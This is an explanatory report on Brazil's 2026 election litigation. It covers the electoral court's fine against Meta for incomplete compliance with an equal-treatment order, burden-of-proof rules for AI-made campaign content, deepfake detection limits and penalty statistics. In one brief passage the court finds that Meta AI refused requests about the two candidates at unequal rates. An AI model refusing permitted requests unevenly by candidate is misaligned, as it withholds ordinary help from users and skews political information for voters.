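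The order covered organic reach only from then on, but it also corrected past failures in advertising. Correio do Povo's *TSE deve confirmar ordem para Meta tratar candidatos com igualdade*, published at the time, was therefore only partly right in predicting that the order would not apply to the past.

The measure on recommendations allowed Meta to exclude posts by candidates' official profiles from its suggestions to users, as long as it did not also exclude posts by their supporters. Meta also excluded posts that an official profile published jointly with another account, citing a technical limit. The court accepted this because Meta did the same to both candidates. But this exclusion disadvantages whichever campaign relies more on joint posts with artists and allies.

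According to Abrão, the order also barred Meta AI from generating propaganda for or against either candidate, so Meta could not have complied by making logos for both.

Bellizze also referred the order to the TSE's president, who could decide whether Meta's compliance plan needed extra supervision.

### The last week before the run-off

On Sunday 18 October, Bellizze gave Meta another 24 hours to prove full compliance and warned that the daily fine would otherwise rise to R$1 million (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *TSE dá 24h para Meta comprovar igualdade na distribuição de conteúdo eleitoral*). Meta replied that it had complied and was treating both candidates alike (Panho, 2026, *O que a Meta disse ao TSE sobre suspeita de favorecimento*). The company also asked for a meeting, at which the court heard Meta and both campaigns (Kusumoto, 2026, *TSE ouve Meta e campanhas de Flávio e Lula*).

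RedeTV!'s *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade no alcance de campanhas* (2026) reported that Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of losses in boosting and delivery. If its complaints were justified, they weaken the coalition's claim that Meta's errors affected only one side.

He joined the suit as an interested third party, someone the claimant has not sued but whose interests the result could affect. His lawyers later filed a motion against Bellizze's decision to limit the case to requests about compliance with the existing order. They apparently also objected to reports that separated the figures by candidate. The TSE rejected the motion, which left him little room to raise his own complaints in the suit. It held that a third party who joins a case must accept it as it stands, and that the original order already required separate figures.

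In the same week, Lula's coalition also accused Meta and X of favouring Flávio Bolsonaro and removing journalistic posts. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the TSE's inspector-general, gave the companies 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content, according to Patriolino (2026), in *Entenda acusações de favorecimento a Flávio que a Meta deve explicar*. Each faced a daily fine of R$500,000 if it did not answer.

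In this second action, Flávio Bolsonaro and his running mate, Alfredo Gaspar, had five days to file a defence (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE dá 24h para Meta e X explicarem tratamento das candidaturas*, 2026). The action was very probably an AIJE, the slower suit over abuse of power, because five days is the usual period in an AIJE and the inspector-general handles such suits in presidential elections.

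### The judgment of 10 November

On 6 November, Meta filed data on reach to contest the coalition's case (Jornal de Brasília, *Meta diz ao TSE que não favoreceu Flávio Bolsonaro em 2026*, 2026). The run-off was over by then, but the TSE held that this did not end the suit, because the court still had to decide whether Meta had obeyed the order and, if not, what the consequences should be.

JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026) describes the final hearing. The coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, listed ads paid for from abroad, negative advertising made with AI and the removal of pro-Lula posts from recommendations. He argued that Meta called everything an error but never explained why the errors affected only one side. Meta's lawyers called the accusations false and said there was no proof of unequal treatment.

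All seven justices agreed to fine the company. Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Toffoli and Aranha had also taken part in September's divided ruling on deepfakes, while Bellizze, Sergio Kukina and Nauê Bernardo had not.

The fine was coercive, which means that its purpose was to make Meta obey the order. The court built it from two daily rates:

| Period | Daily fine | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | R$500,000 | R$1.5 million |
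| 6 days | R$1 million | R$6 million |
| 9 days | | R$7.5 million |

The summary gives no dates for the nine days, but they fit the period from 17 to 25 October. The first order's 48-hour deadline expired on the 17th, and the 24-hour deadline that Bellizze set on the 18th expired on the 19th. The six days at the higher rate would then run from the 20th to the run-off on the 25th.

The court based the amount on Meta's conduct as a whole rather than setting a sum for each unmet measure, citing delay, incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency. Macia adds that Meta had replaced some of the court's deadlines with its own. It had also filed reports in English, aggregated data and general statements that were hard to check.

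The TSE held that Meta's fine had nothing to do with any intention to favour a candidate, which nobody had proved. The ruling therefore left open whether Meta had favoured one. Reports on the case sometimes blurred the distinction between the fine and a finding of favouritism. For example, the title of Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) describes the fine as one for unequal treatment.

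The court found unequal effects only in Meta AI's refusal rates, and the company did not prove that it had fully corrected them. For the feeds, the court found only that Meta's general assurances were not enough to show compliance.

Bellizze refused the coalition's requests to raise the fine to R$10 million and to declare that Meta had offended the dignity of the courts, a finding similar to contempt. The justices also kept the technical documents on Meta's algorithms secret. The coalition could see the company's proof of compliance but not its trade secrets, and it could view some of the proof only at the court's registry, without making copies.

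The fine goes to the fund that gives public subsidies to political parties, not to Lula's party. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant would normally receive such a fine. Because the fund pays most established parties, some of the money should eventually reach the Liberal Party.

The R$7.5 million fine was very small for a company of Meta's size. It was about twice the R$3.6 million that, according to Metrópoles, Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign paid Meta for boosting in the final weeks of the race. The TSE considered the fine proportionate to the company's means, but a larger platform could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business.

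### After the judgment

The court's summary shows that the TSE decided the representation, granting the coalition's claim in part. JC reports that the fine did not end the case and that the TSE would continue to investigate whether Meta had favoured anyone. Because the representation has been decided, any further investigation will have to take place in other proceedings, such as the action before the inspector-general. By 14 November, Meta faced 11 suits over the presidential race, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026). Some concerned alleged interference by algorithms, and others concerned false content or compliance with election rules.

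News reports on the judgment do not mention an appeal. Meta could ask the TSE to clarify its decision, but the constitution makes the court's rulings in a case like this final unless they are unconstitutional. Meta would therefore have to persuade the STF that the order or the fine was unconstitutional, perhaps by arguing that the TSE had created a duty that Congress never enacted.

### How anyone could show unequal reach

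Audience figures alone prove little about whether a platform treats candidates equally, as Meta's defence shows. The company told the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that Flávio Bolsonaro posted less often than Lula and reached more people per post, but that Lula reached more people in total (Richter, 2026, *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas*).

If one candidate publishes 20 posts a day that each reach a million people, and another publishes eight that each reach two million, the first leads on total reach, by 20 million to 16 million, and the second leads on reach per post. The same ranking system could produce both results, and each campaign can cite the measure on which it trails as evidence of unfair treatment. The totals also count a person again for every post they see. Meta objected that outside studies had ignored the campaigns' different strategies and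 had counted repeated views of the same video.

Meta said that reach also depends on viewing time, likes, comments and competition from other content. A fair comparison should account for these factors, but adjusting for them can hide real bias. If a platform secretly shows a post to fewer people, the post will get fewer likes and comments. An analyst who then adjusts for likes and comments may conclude that the post was simply unpopular, when the restriction caused the low engagement.

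A better method is to compare each candidate with their own past. Researchers could measure how much Lula's reach per post changed on a particular day and subtract the change in Flávio Bolsonaro's. This removes the effect of permanent differences between their audiences and of anything that affected both equally, such as a worldwide counting error. The method fails if something else affected only one of them that day, such as a scandal or a popular television interview.

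Researchers can also create pairs of test accounts that behave identically except that one follows Lula and the other follows Flávio Bolsonaro, then record how often each account sees its candidate's posts. But real supporters of the two men differ in age, interests and friends, and a platform's ranking system responds to all of these. Researchers would also need many test accounts, and platforms often delete accounts that they recognise as automated.

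Journalists could test Meta AI by changing only the candidate in a request. Only Meta can run a comparable test on a feed. It could take a real post, change only the candidate's identity in the data and run it through the ranking system again. If the score changed, the system would be treating the candidates differently, but the cause could still be innocent, such as a difference in how users had responded to each candidate.

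Ferraro's argument about one-sided errors doesn't require an estimate of reach. If errors were independent and equally likely to hit either campaign, five errors would all hit the same one only about 6% of the time. But the errors may have shared a cause. The software also has more chances to make mistakes with a campaign that posts more, and according to Meta, Lula's campaign posted more. The calculation also requires a full list of errors affecting both campaigns, but the coalition had reason to look only for those that hurt Lula.

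If the law guarantees candidates the same rules and not the same audience, as Bellizze's definition holds, a court should look first at Meta's records of what it did to each candidate's posts, because they are more direct evidence than audience figures. These records would include every filter, reduction in distribution and exclusion from recommendations, with the date and the reason. Audience figures would then help the court decide which records to examine more closely.

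A representation is badly suited to judging a platform's compliance, because the defendant holds the most important records and the procedure doesn't allow expert examination. Bellizze partly addressed this by ordering Meta to explain itself and then judging the quality of its answers. That put pressure on the company during the campaign, but the court still had to rely on documents that Meta had chosen and written.

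An AIJE could allow an expert to examine the records properly, but Meta may have changed its ranking system many times by the time the court appoints one. Unless the company has kept the October version and the data that version used, nobody will be able to repeat the test. For a future election, the TSE could order platforms to preserve both from the first day of the campaign, and let an independent expert examine them without publishing the trade secrets.

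## Proving a violation and punishing it

In the suit over equal treatment, Meta held most of the evidence. In a dispute over a video, whoever made the video usually has the best evidence, and the person complaining may have only a compressed copy from WhatsApp or Instagram. Since March 2026, a judge has been able to address this by making the accused prove that the video is lawful.

### Who has to prove what

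Electoral courts apply the Code of Civil Procedure where election law has no rule of its own. Under article 373, claimants must normally prove the facts behind their claims. A candidate who complains about an unlabelled AI video must therefore prove that AI made or altered it, that it had no label and that the defendant published it. A screenshot may be enough for the last two points.

Sometimes the video itself is enough to show that AI was used. In the TSE's order on Lindbergh Farias's football video, André Mendonça inferred the "apparent" use of AI from the images, since the match had never taken place. A judge has no such clue when a cloned voice is used in what sounds like a secretly recorded conversation.

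Under Article 9-I, as approved by the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, a judge may shift the burden of proof when manipulation is so technically difficult to prove that doing so would be "excessively onerous" for the claimant. The article applies to formal complaints about AI-made content that may break articles 9-B to 9-E, which cover labels, deepfakes, falsehoods about the election and platforms' duties. Shifting the burden is always optional, and a judge who does it must give reasons.

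The accused must then prove that the content is lawful by showing two things:

- how they used AI, and at which stages of production;
- that the information in the content is true.

Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure already lets judges reassign the burden of proof, with two protections that article 9-I does not repeat. The judge must give the party a chance to meet the new burden, and may not impose one that is impossible or excessively difficult to meet. A defence lawyer can cite both protections, because the code applies where election law has gaps.

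The duty to prove truth is harder to justify. TRE-PB's *Recurso Eleitoral (11548)* (2025), a ruling by the regional court of Paraíba, quotes case law that a claim counts as knowingly untrue only if it is flagrantly false and beyond dispute. If a campaign writes that the governor closed three clinics, the governor must show that the claim meets that standard. If an AI narrator reads out the same sentence and the judge shifts the burden, the campaign must prove that the clinics closed, even though the AI voice has not made the claim any harder to check.

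Truth is also no defence to the deepfake ban, which applies even when the words are accurate. A defendant who admits that AI cloned a politician's voice may prove the claimant's case.

### A genuine recording that its target calls fake

Suppose a waiter records a candidate for governor telling donors that she will cut pensions, and a rival campaign posts the audio. The candidate replies that AI cloned her voice and asks the judge to shift the burden of proof.

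If the judge agrees, the campaign must prove that it did not use AI at any stage. The original file on the waiter's phone and written statements from other guests would help. But the campaign may have received the audio through a chain of forwarded messages, or the waiter may be afraid to come forward. The campaign must also prove that the information is true, which should mean only that the candidate said the words, not that she intends to cut pensions.

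The judge should refuse the request until the candidate offers some evidence. She knows where she was that evening and who was with her, so disputing the recording may not be excessively onerous for her. Article 9-I does not expressly require this evidence, but without it a politician could disown a real recording just by calling it AI and leave the other side to prove it is real.

Artigo 19 (2026), the free-expression group that published Boselli and colleagues' analysis, considers the article well-intentioned. Its main objection is that campaigns could use the article against authentic material, forcing rivals to produce proof that is costly or impossible to obtain. People who edit videos informally leave no reliable record of whether they used AI, and many popular generators keep no verifiable record either.

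The argument for shifting the burden of proof to the defendant is that otherwise the makers of the most convincing fakes would be the hardest to sue. The burden is fair to a professional campaign, which knows which tools it used and can easily keep its raw footage and project files. It is much less fair to someone who received a file from a stranger.

The requirement to give reasons should help judges make this distinction. A judge who merely repeats the phrase "technical difficulty" gives the losing side a good ground for appeal, but the appeal may succeed only after the vote. Defendants have only two days to answer, so they may already have filed a complete defence by the time the judge shifts the burden of proof. Judges should therefore announce the shift when they first notify the defendant, though article 9-I doesn't require it.

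### A voter who shared a clip

These rules often will not cover a voter who reposts an AI-made clip without knowing its origin. They exempt private messages and protect most of what identifiable voters post in public.

If somebody sues the voter anyway and the court shifts the burden of proof, the voter would find it almost impossible to meet, because they cannot describe how a stranger made the clip. Artigo 19 raises the same problem about reposted and remixed content. The code's ban on impossible burdens is the voter's best defence. The wording of article 9-I also helps a little, since it puts the duty to explain the production on "the person responsible", which describes a campaign better than someone who shared the clip.

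The sensible outcome is to remove the clip if it is unlawful, spare the voter a fine and look for the account that first posted it. Candidates who share such clips can expect less leniency because they are responsible for their own advertising.

### The experts available to judges

Article 9-J lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ specialists in digital forensics and AI. Candidates and parties can still hire other experts. Artigo 19 welcomed the provision, which it expected to make decisions faster and better founded.

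But the article does not require any court to sign an agreement, and it sets no deadline or technical standard for the experts' opinions. A deadline matters because a university laboratory can help in a representation only if it delivers a short written opinion within a day or two.

The TSE also created an advisory council on the integrity of election information, with specialists from ten fields (TSE (2026)). The council's tasks included monitoring the misuse of AI, writing studies and opinions, and suggesting partnerships with universities, according to Jornal na Net's *TSE cria conselho para monitorar desinformação e uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). The court was therefore still seeking suggestions for partners five months after it adopted article 9-J.

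The court had not yet chosen the council's members when it announced the council on 7 August. Crítica's *TSE cria conselho para monitorar desinformação e IA nas eleições* (2026) reported that the council would meet monthly until 31 December, which left time for about three meetings before the run-off. It was to advise the TSE's president, not to examine disputed videos for judges.

AI companies could be another source of evidence. In September, Correio Braziliense listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs among the firms cooperating with the TSE. A company may be able to tell a judge that its tool made a recording, but ruling out its tool proves little, because the maker could have used another one. Judges would have had better evidence if the TSE had accepted a proposal from the consultation that toolmakers mark their output and keep records of political requests.

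### How reliable detection tools are

Pesquisa FAPESP describes how Recod.ai, a laboratory at Unicamp, examined a video of a supposed explosion in Haifa. One of the laboratory's tools works only on still images, so a doctoral student, Mateus de Padua Vicente, had to check the video frame by frame. The analysis found smoke without texture, blurred buildings and light that did not match the sun's position. Vicente concluded that the video was probably fake.

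Another of the laboratory's tools analyses the faces of well-known people. In a fake video of Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, it detected unnatural facial movements and a watch that changed model. Clues like these are useful in court because a judge can see the watch change.

Neither method works on a voice message, which has no frames or faces, yet a digital-law specialist interviewed by Correio Braziliense considered cloned audio the greatest risk of the campaign. Compression makes detection harder for both sound and pictures. Apps discard fine detail to make files smaller, which can erase the traces used for detection and make genuine footage look unnaturally smooth.

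Vicente says that real cases expose limits that do not appear in standard test datasets. A tool's high score on those datasets is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a clip that people have forwarded several times. A voice detector trained mostly on English may also make different mistakes with Brazilian Portuguese.

In the most relevant Brazilian test, by Lupa and FAAP, detection tools frequently missed viral AI-made content. The test used real political items as they had circulated, but all of them were AI-made, so it could not show how often the tools mistake genuine content for fake. Such false alarms are the greater danger in court, because they can lead to a fine for publishing a genuine recording. Artigo 19 warns that automatic detectors still have high error rates and are especially unreliable as the only expert evidence.

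Even a tool with a known error rate can mislead a judge. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings:

| Out of 100 disputed recordings | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 are fake | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 20 are fake | 18 | 8 | 31% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but when it flags a recording as fake, it is ten times as likely to be wrong in the second. The more often politicians disown genuine recordings, the weaker this evidence becomes. Before relying on a detector, a judge should ask for its false positive and false negative rates on compressed Portuguese recordings, and for other evidence about where the clip came from.

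### The scale of penalties

| Consequence | Size | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Often within 24 hours, with a daily fine for disobedience | The content breaks the rules, or probably does in an urgent case |
| Fine | R$5,000 to R$30,000 | A representation succeeds |
| Criminal conviction | Two months to a year of detention, or a fine of 120 to 150 daily units; a third to a half more if online | Someone knowingly spreads untrue facts about a party or candidate that could influence voters |
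| Loss of candidacy or mandate | Also eight years without the right to stand | An AIJE proves serious abuse of power or misuse of the media |

The legal basis for the fine is weaker than its regular use suggests. The fine comes from article 57-D of Law 9.504, which bans anonymity in online campaigning. In a case from the 2022 election, the TSE held that the article did not expressly limit the fine to anonymous posts, and it applied the fine to falsehoods published by named people. Regional courts then used it for deepfakes. The TSE needed a fine that already existed in statute because it may not create penalties by resolution, but its interpretation is still a stretch. Congress could settle the matter by adding a fine for unlawful AI content.

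Article 323 of the Electoral Code defines the crime. According to a presentation by the Ministério Público Eleitoral, the prosecution service for elections, the same penalties apply to anyone who produces, offers or sells a video with untrue content about parties or candidates. With the increase for online offences, the maximum sentence is 18 months. An accurate AI video without a label is not a crime under this article. Prosecutors can't use article 9-I to make a defendant prove innocence, because it covers only representations.

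The same limit makes the most serious electoral penalty harder to obtain. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), adopted on the same day as the advertising rules, classifies unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. According to an article in Correio da Manhã (2026), the aim is to prevent synthetic fraud from compromising the freedom of the vote, not to restrict legitimate debate. But someone who wants a governor removed cannot clearly rely on a shifted burden of proof, which is fair given what is at stake.

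### A fake newsreader in Pocinhos

A case from Pocinhos, a small town in Paraíba, shows how an ordinary suit works. On 11 September 2024, a candidate for the town council posted an Instagram Story in which William Bonner, presenter of Brazil's best-known television news programme, seemed to announce that the programme had found the best council candidate of 2024. The fake Bonner told viewers to memorise the name and number on the screen. She had reposted a supporter's version and also published the whole video with her campaign's registration number.

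A rival coalition sued. The local judge decided that the manipulation was evident from watching the video and fined the candidate R$6,500 for breaking the deepfake ban in article 9-C. On appeal, she argued that:

- the 2024 rules were too recent to apply to that year's election;
- she had been too busy campaigning to notice that the video was artificial;
- the Story had lasted only 24 hours and could not have affected the election;
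- the law provided no fine for deepfakes, and she had not posted anonymously.

TRE-PB unanimously rejected the appeal on 16 September 2025. It held that a candidate is responsible for the advertising she publishes even if she did not know it was manipulated. It considered the fine proportionate because it was only slightly above the minimum and she had posted the video close to the election.

The coalition had no difficulty proving manipulation because the judge could see it. Under the TSE's definition of September 2026, such visible manipulation could help the defence, because a crude fake may no longer count as a deepfake. The ban still covers realistic fakes, which are the hardest to prove, so the September ruling made article 9-I more important.

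Other regional rulings quoted in the Pocinhos judgment had mixed results. The court in Paraná fined a private citizen R$5,000 for paying to boost an AI-altered image that had no label. The fine was for the boosting, which only campaigns may buy. The court in Amazonas dismissed a complaint about labelling because the platform had automatically added a notice that voters could see and understand. That decision is generous to campaigns, since article 9-B requires them to add the label themselves.

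### Whether anyone has lost a mandate

It is unclear whether any politician has lost a mandate over AI content. The best-known case from 2024, Evandro Leitão's, ended only in a fine, but a local judge could have removed a small-town councillor without attracting national attention.

The Ministério Público Eleitoral cites a precedent that did not involve AI, in which a state deputy from Paraná lost his mandate for unfounded online attacks on the voting system. The STF restored the TSE's decision against him in June 2022, more than three years after the election in which he won the seat. A realistic deepfake that reached millions of voters could plausibly meet the same standard, but the claimant would have to show who was behind it and how serious its effect was.

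### How many suits, and how they ended

By 21 October 2026, four days before the run-off, the TSE had registered 804 suits about technology in the presidential race, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). That was about two and a half times the 2022 total of 325. The 2018 total was 388.

Meio News does not count the suits that involved AI separately. The total also includes disputes over social media and over when a WhatsApp channel counts as part of a campaign. The report does not give the number of suits that succeeded or their average length.

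*Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições* (Azevedo, 2025) analysed 101 regional court rulings on alleged deepfakes in the 2024 municipal elections. The study focused on political violence against women, but the main targets in these cases were white men. Some judges looked at manipulation, truthfulness and potential harm, while those who found no deepfake also considered the content's purpose and where it had appeared. The study leaves out complaints that ended with a local judge's decision.

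The dates of four prominent cases give some idea of speed:

| Case | Published | Ruling | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake newsreader, Pocinhos | 11 September 2024 | 16 September 2025 | 370 days | Fine of R$6,500 |
| Fake celebrity endorsements, Fortaleza | 2024 campaign | 8 May 2026 | More than 18 months | Fine of R$15,000 |
| Lindbergh Farias's football video | 13 June 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 62 days | Removal order confirmed |
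| Liberal Party's convention video | 25 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 38 days | No action |

The 2026 cases moved faster partly because presidential election cases start at the TSE, while municipal cases start with a local judge and can go through two appeals. The figure for the football video also overstates the delay, because Mendonça had ordered its removal before the full court voted. Urgent orders can take effect during a campaign, but a final decision on a fine may come long after it ends.

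AIJEs are slower still. By late October, the TSE's inspector-general had admitted 12 AIJEs over the presidential race. Lawyers linked to the campaigns told Meio News that they expected judgments closer to the 2030 election. By then, a winner would have served most of the four-year term, so losing the mandate would have little effect. The ban on standing for office would be the more serious penalty, and the only one of the two that could affect a losing candidate.

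### What the counts cannot show about deterrence

Court statistics don't count the people whom the rules deterred from publishing a fake. A rise in lawsuits could mean that campaigns broke the rules more often, that the 2026 rules gave lawyers more grounds to sue, or that campaigns sued to attract publicity. The number of suits fell between 2018 and 2022, but few people would conclude that online campaigning had become more honest.

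The earlier totals are also a poor baseline for AI because the TSE had no rules specific to AI in either year. One video can lead to several suits, and a fake that circulates only in private chats may lead to none.

The fines may be too small to deter well-funded campaigns. If one unlawful video in ten led to the maximum fine of R$30,000, the expected cost would be R$3,000 per video. That could be a significant sum for a council candidate in Pocinhos but a minor expense for a presidential campaign. An AIJE is a much greater threat, though a campaign can reduce that risk by leaving fakes to anonymous supporters.

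A better test would measure how often the same official accounts posted deepfakes or unlabelled AI content before and after a well-publicised penalty. Researchers would need to compare these accounts with others that faced no similar risk, because campaigns also change what they post as the vote approaches.
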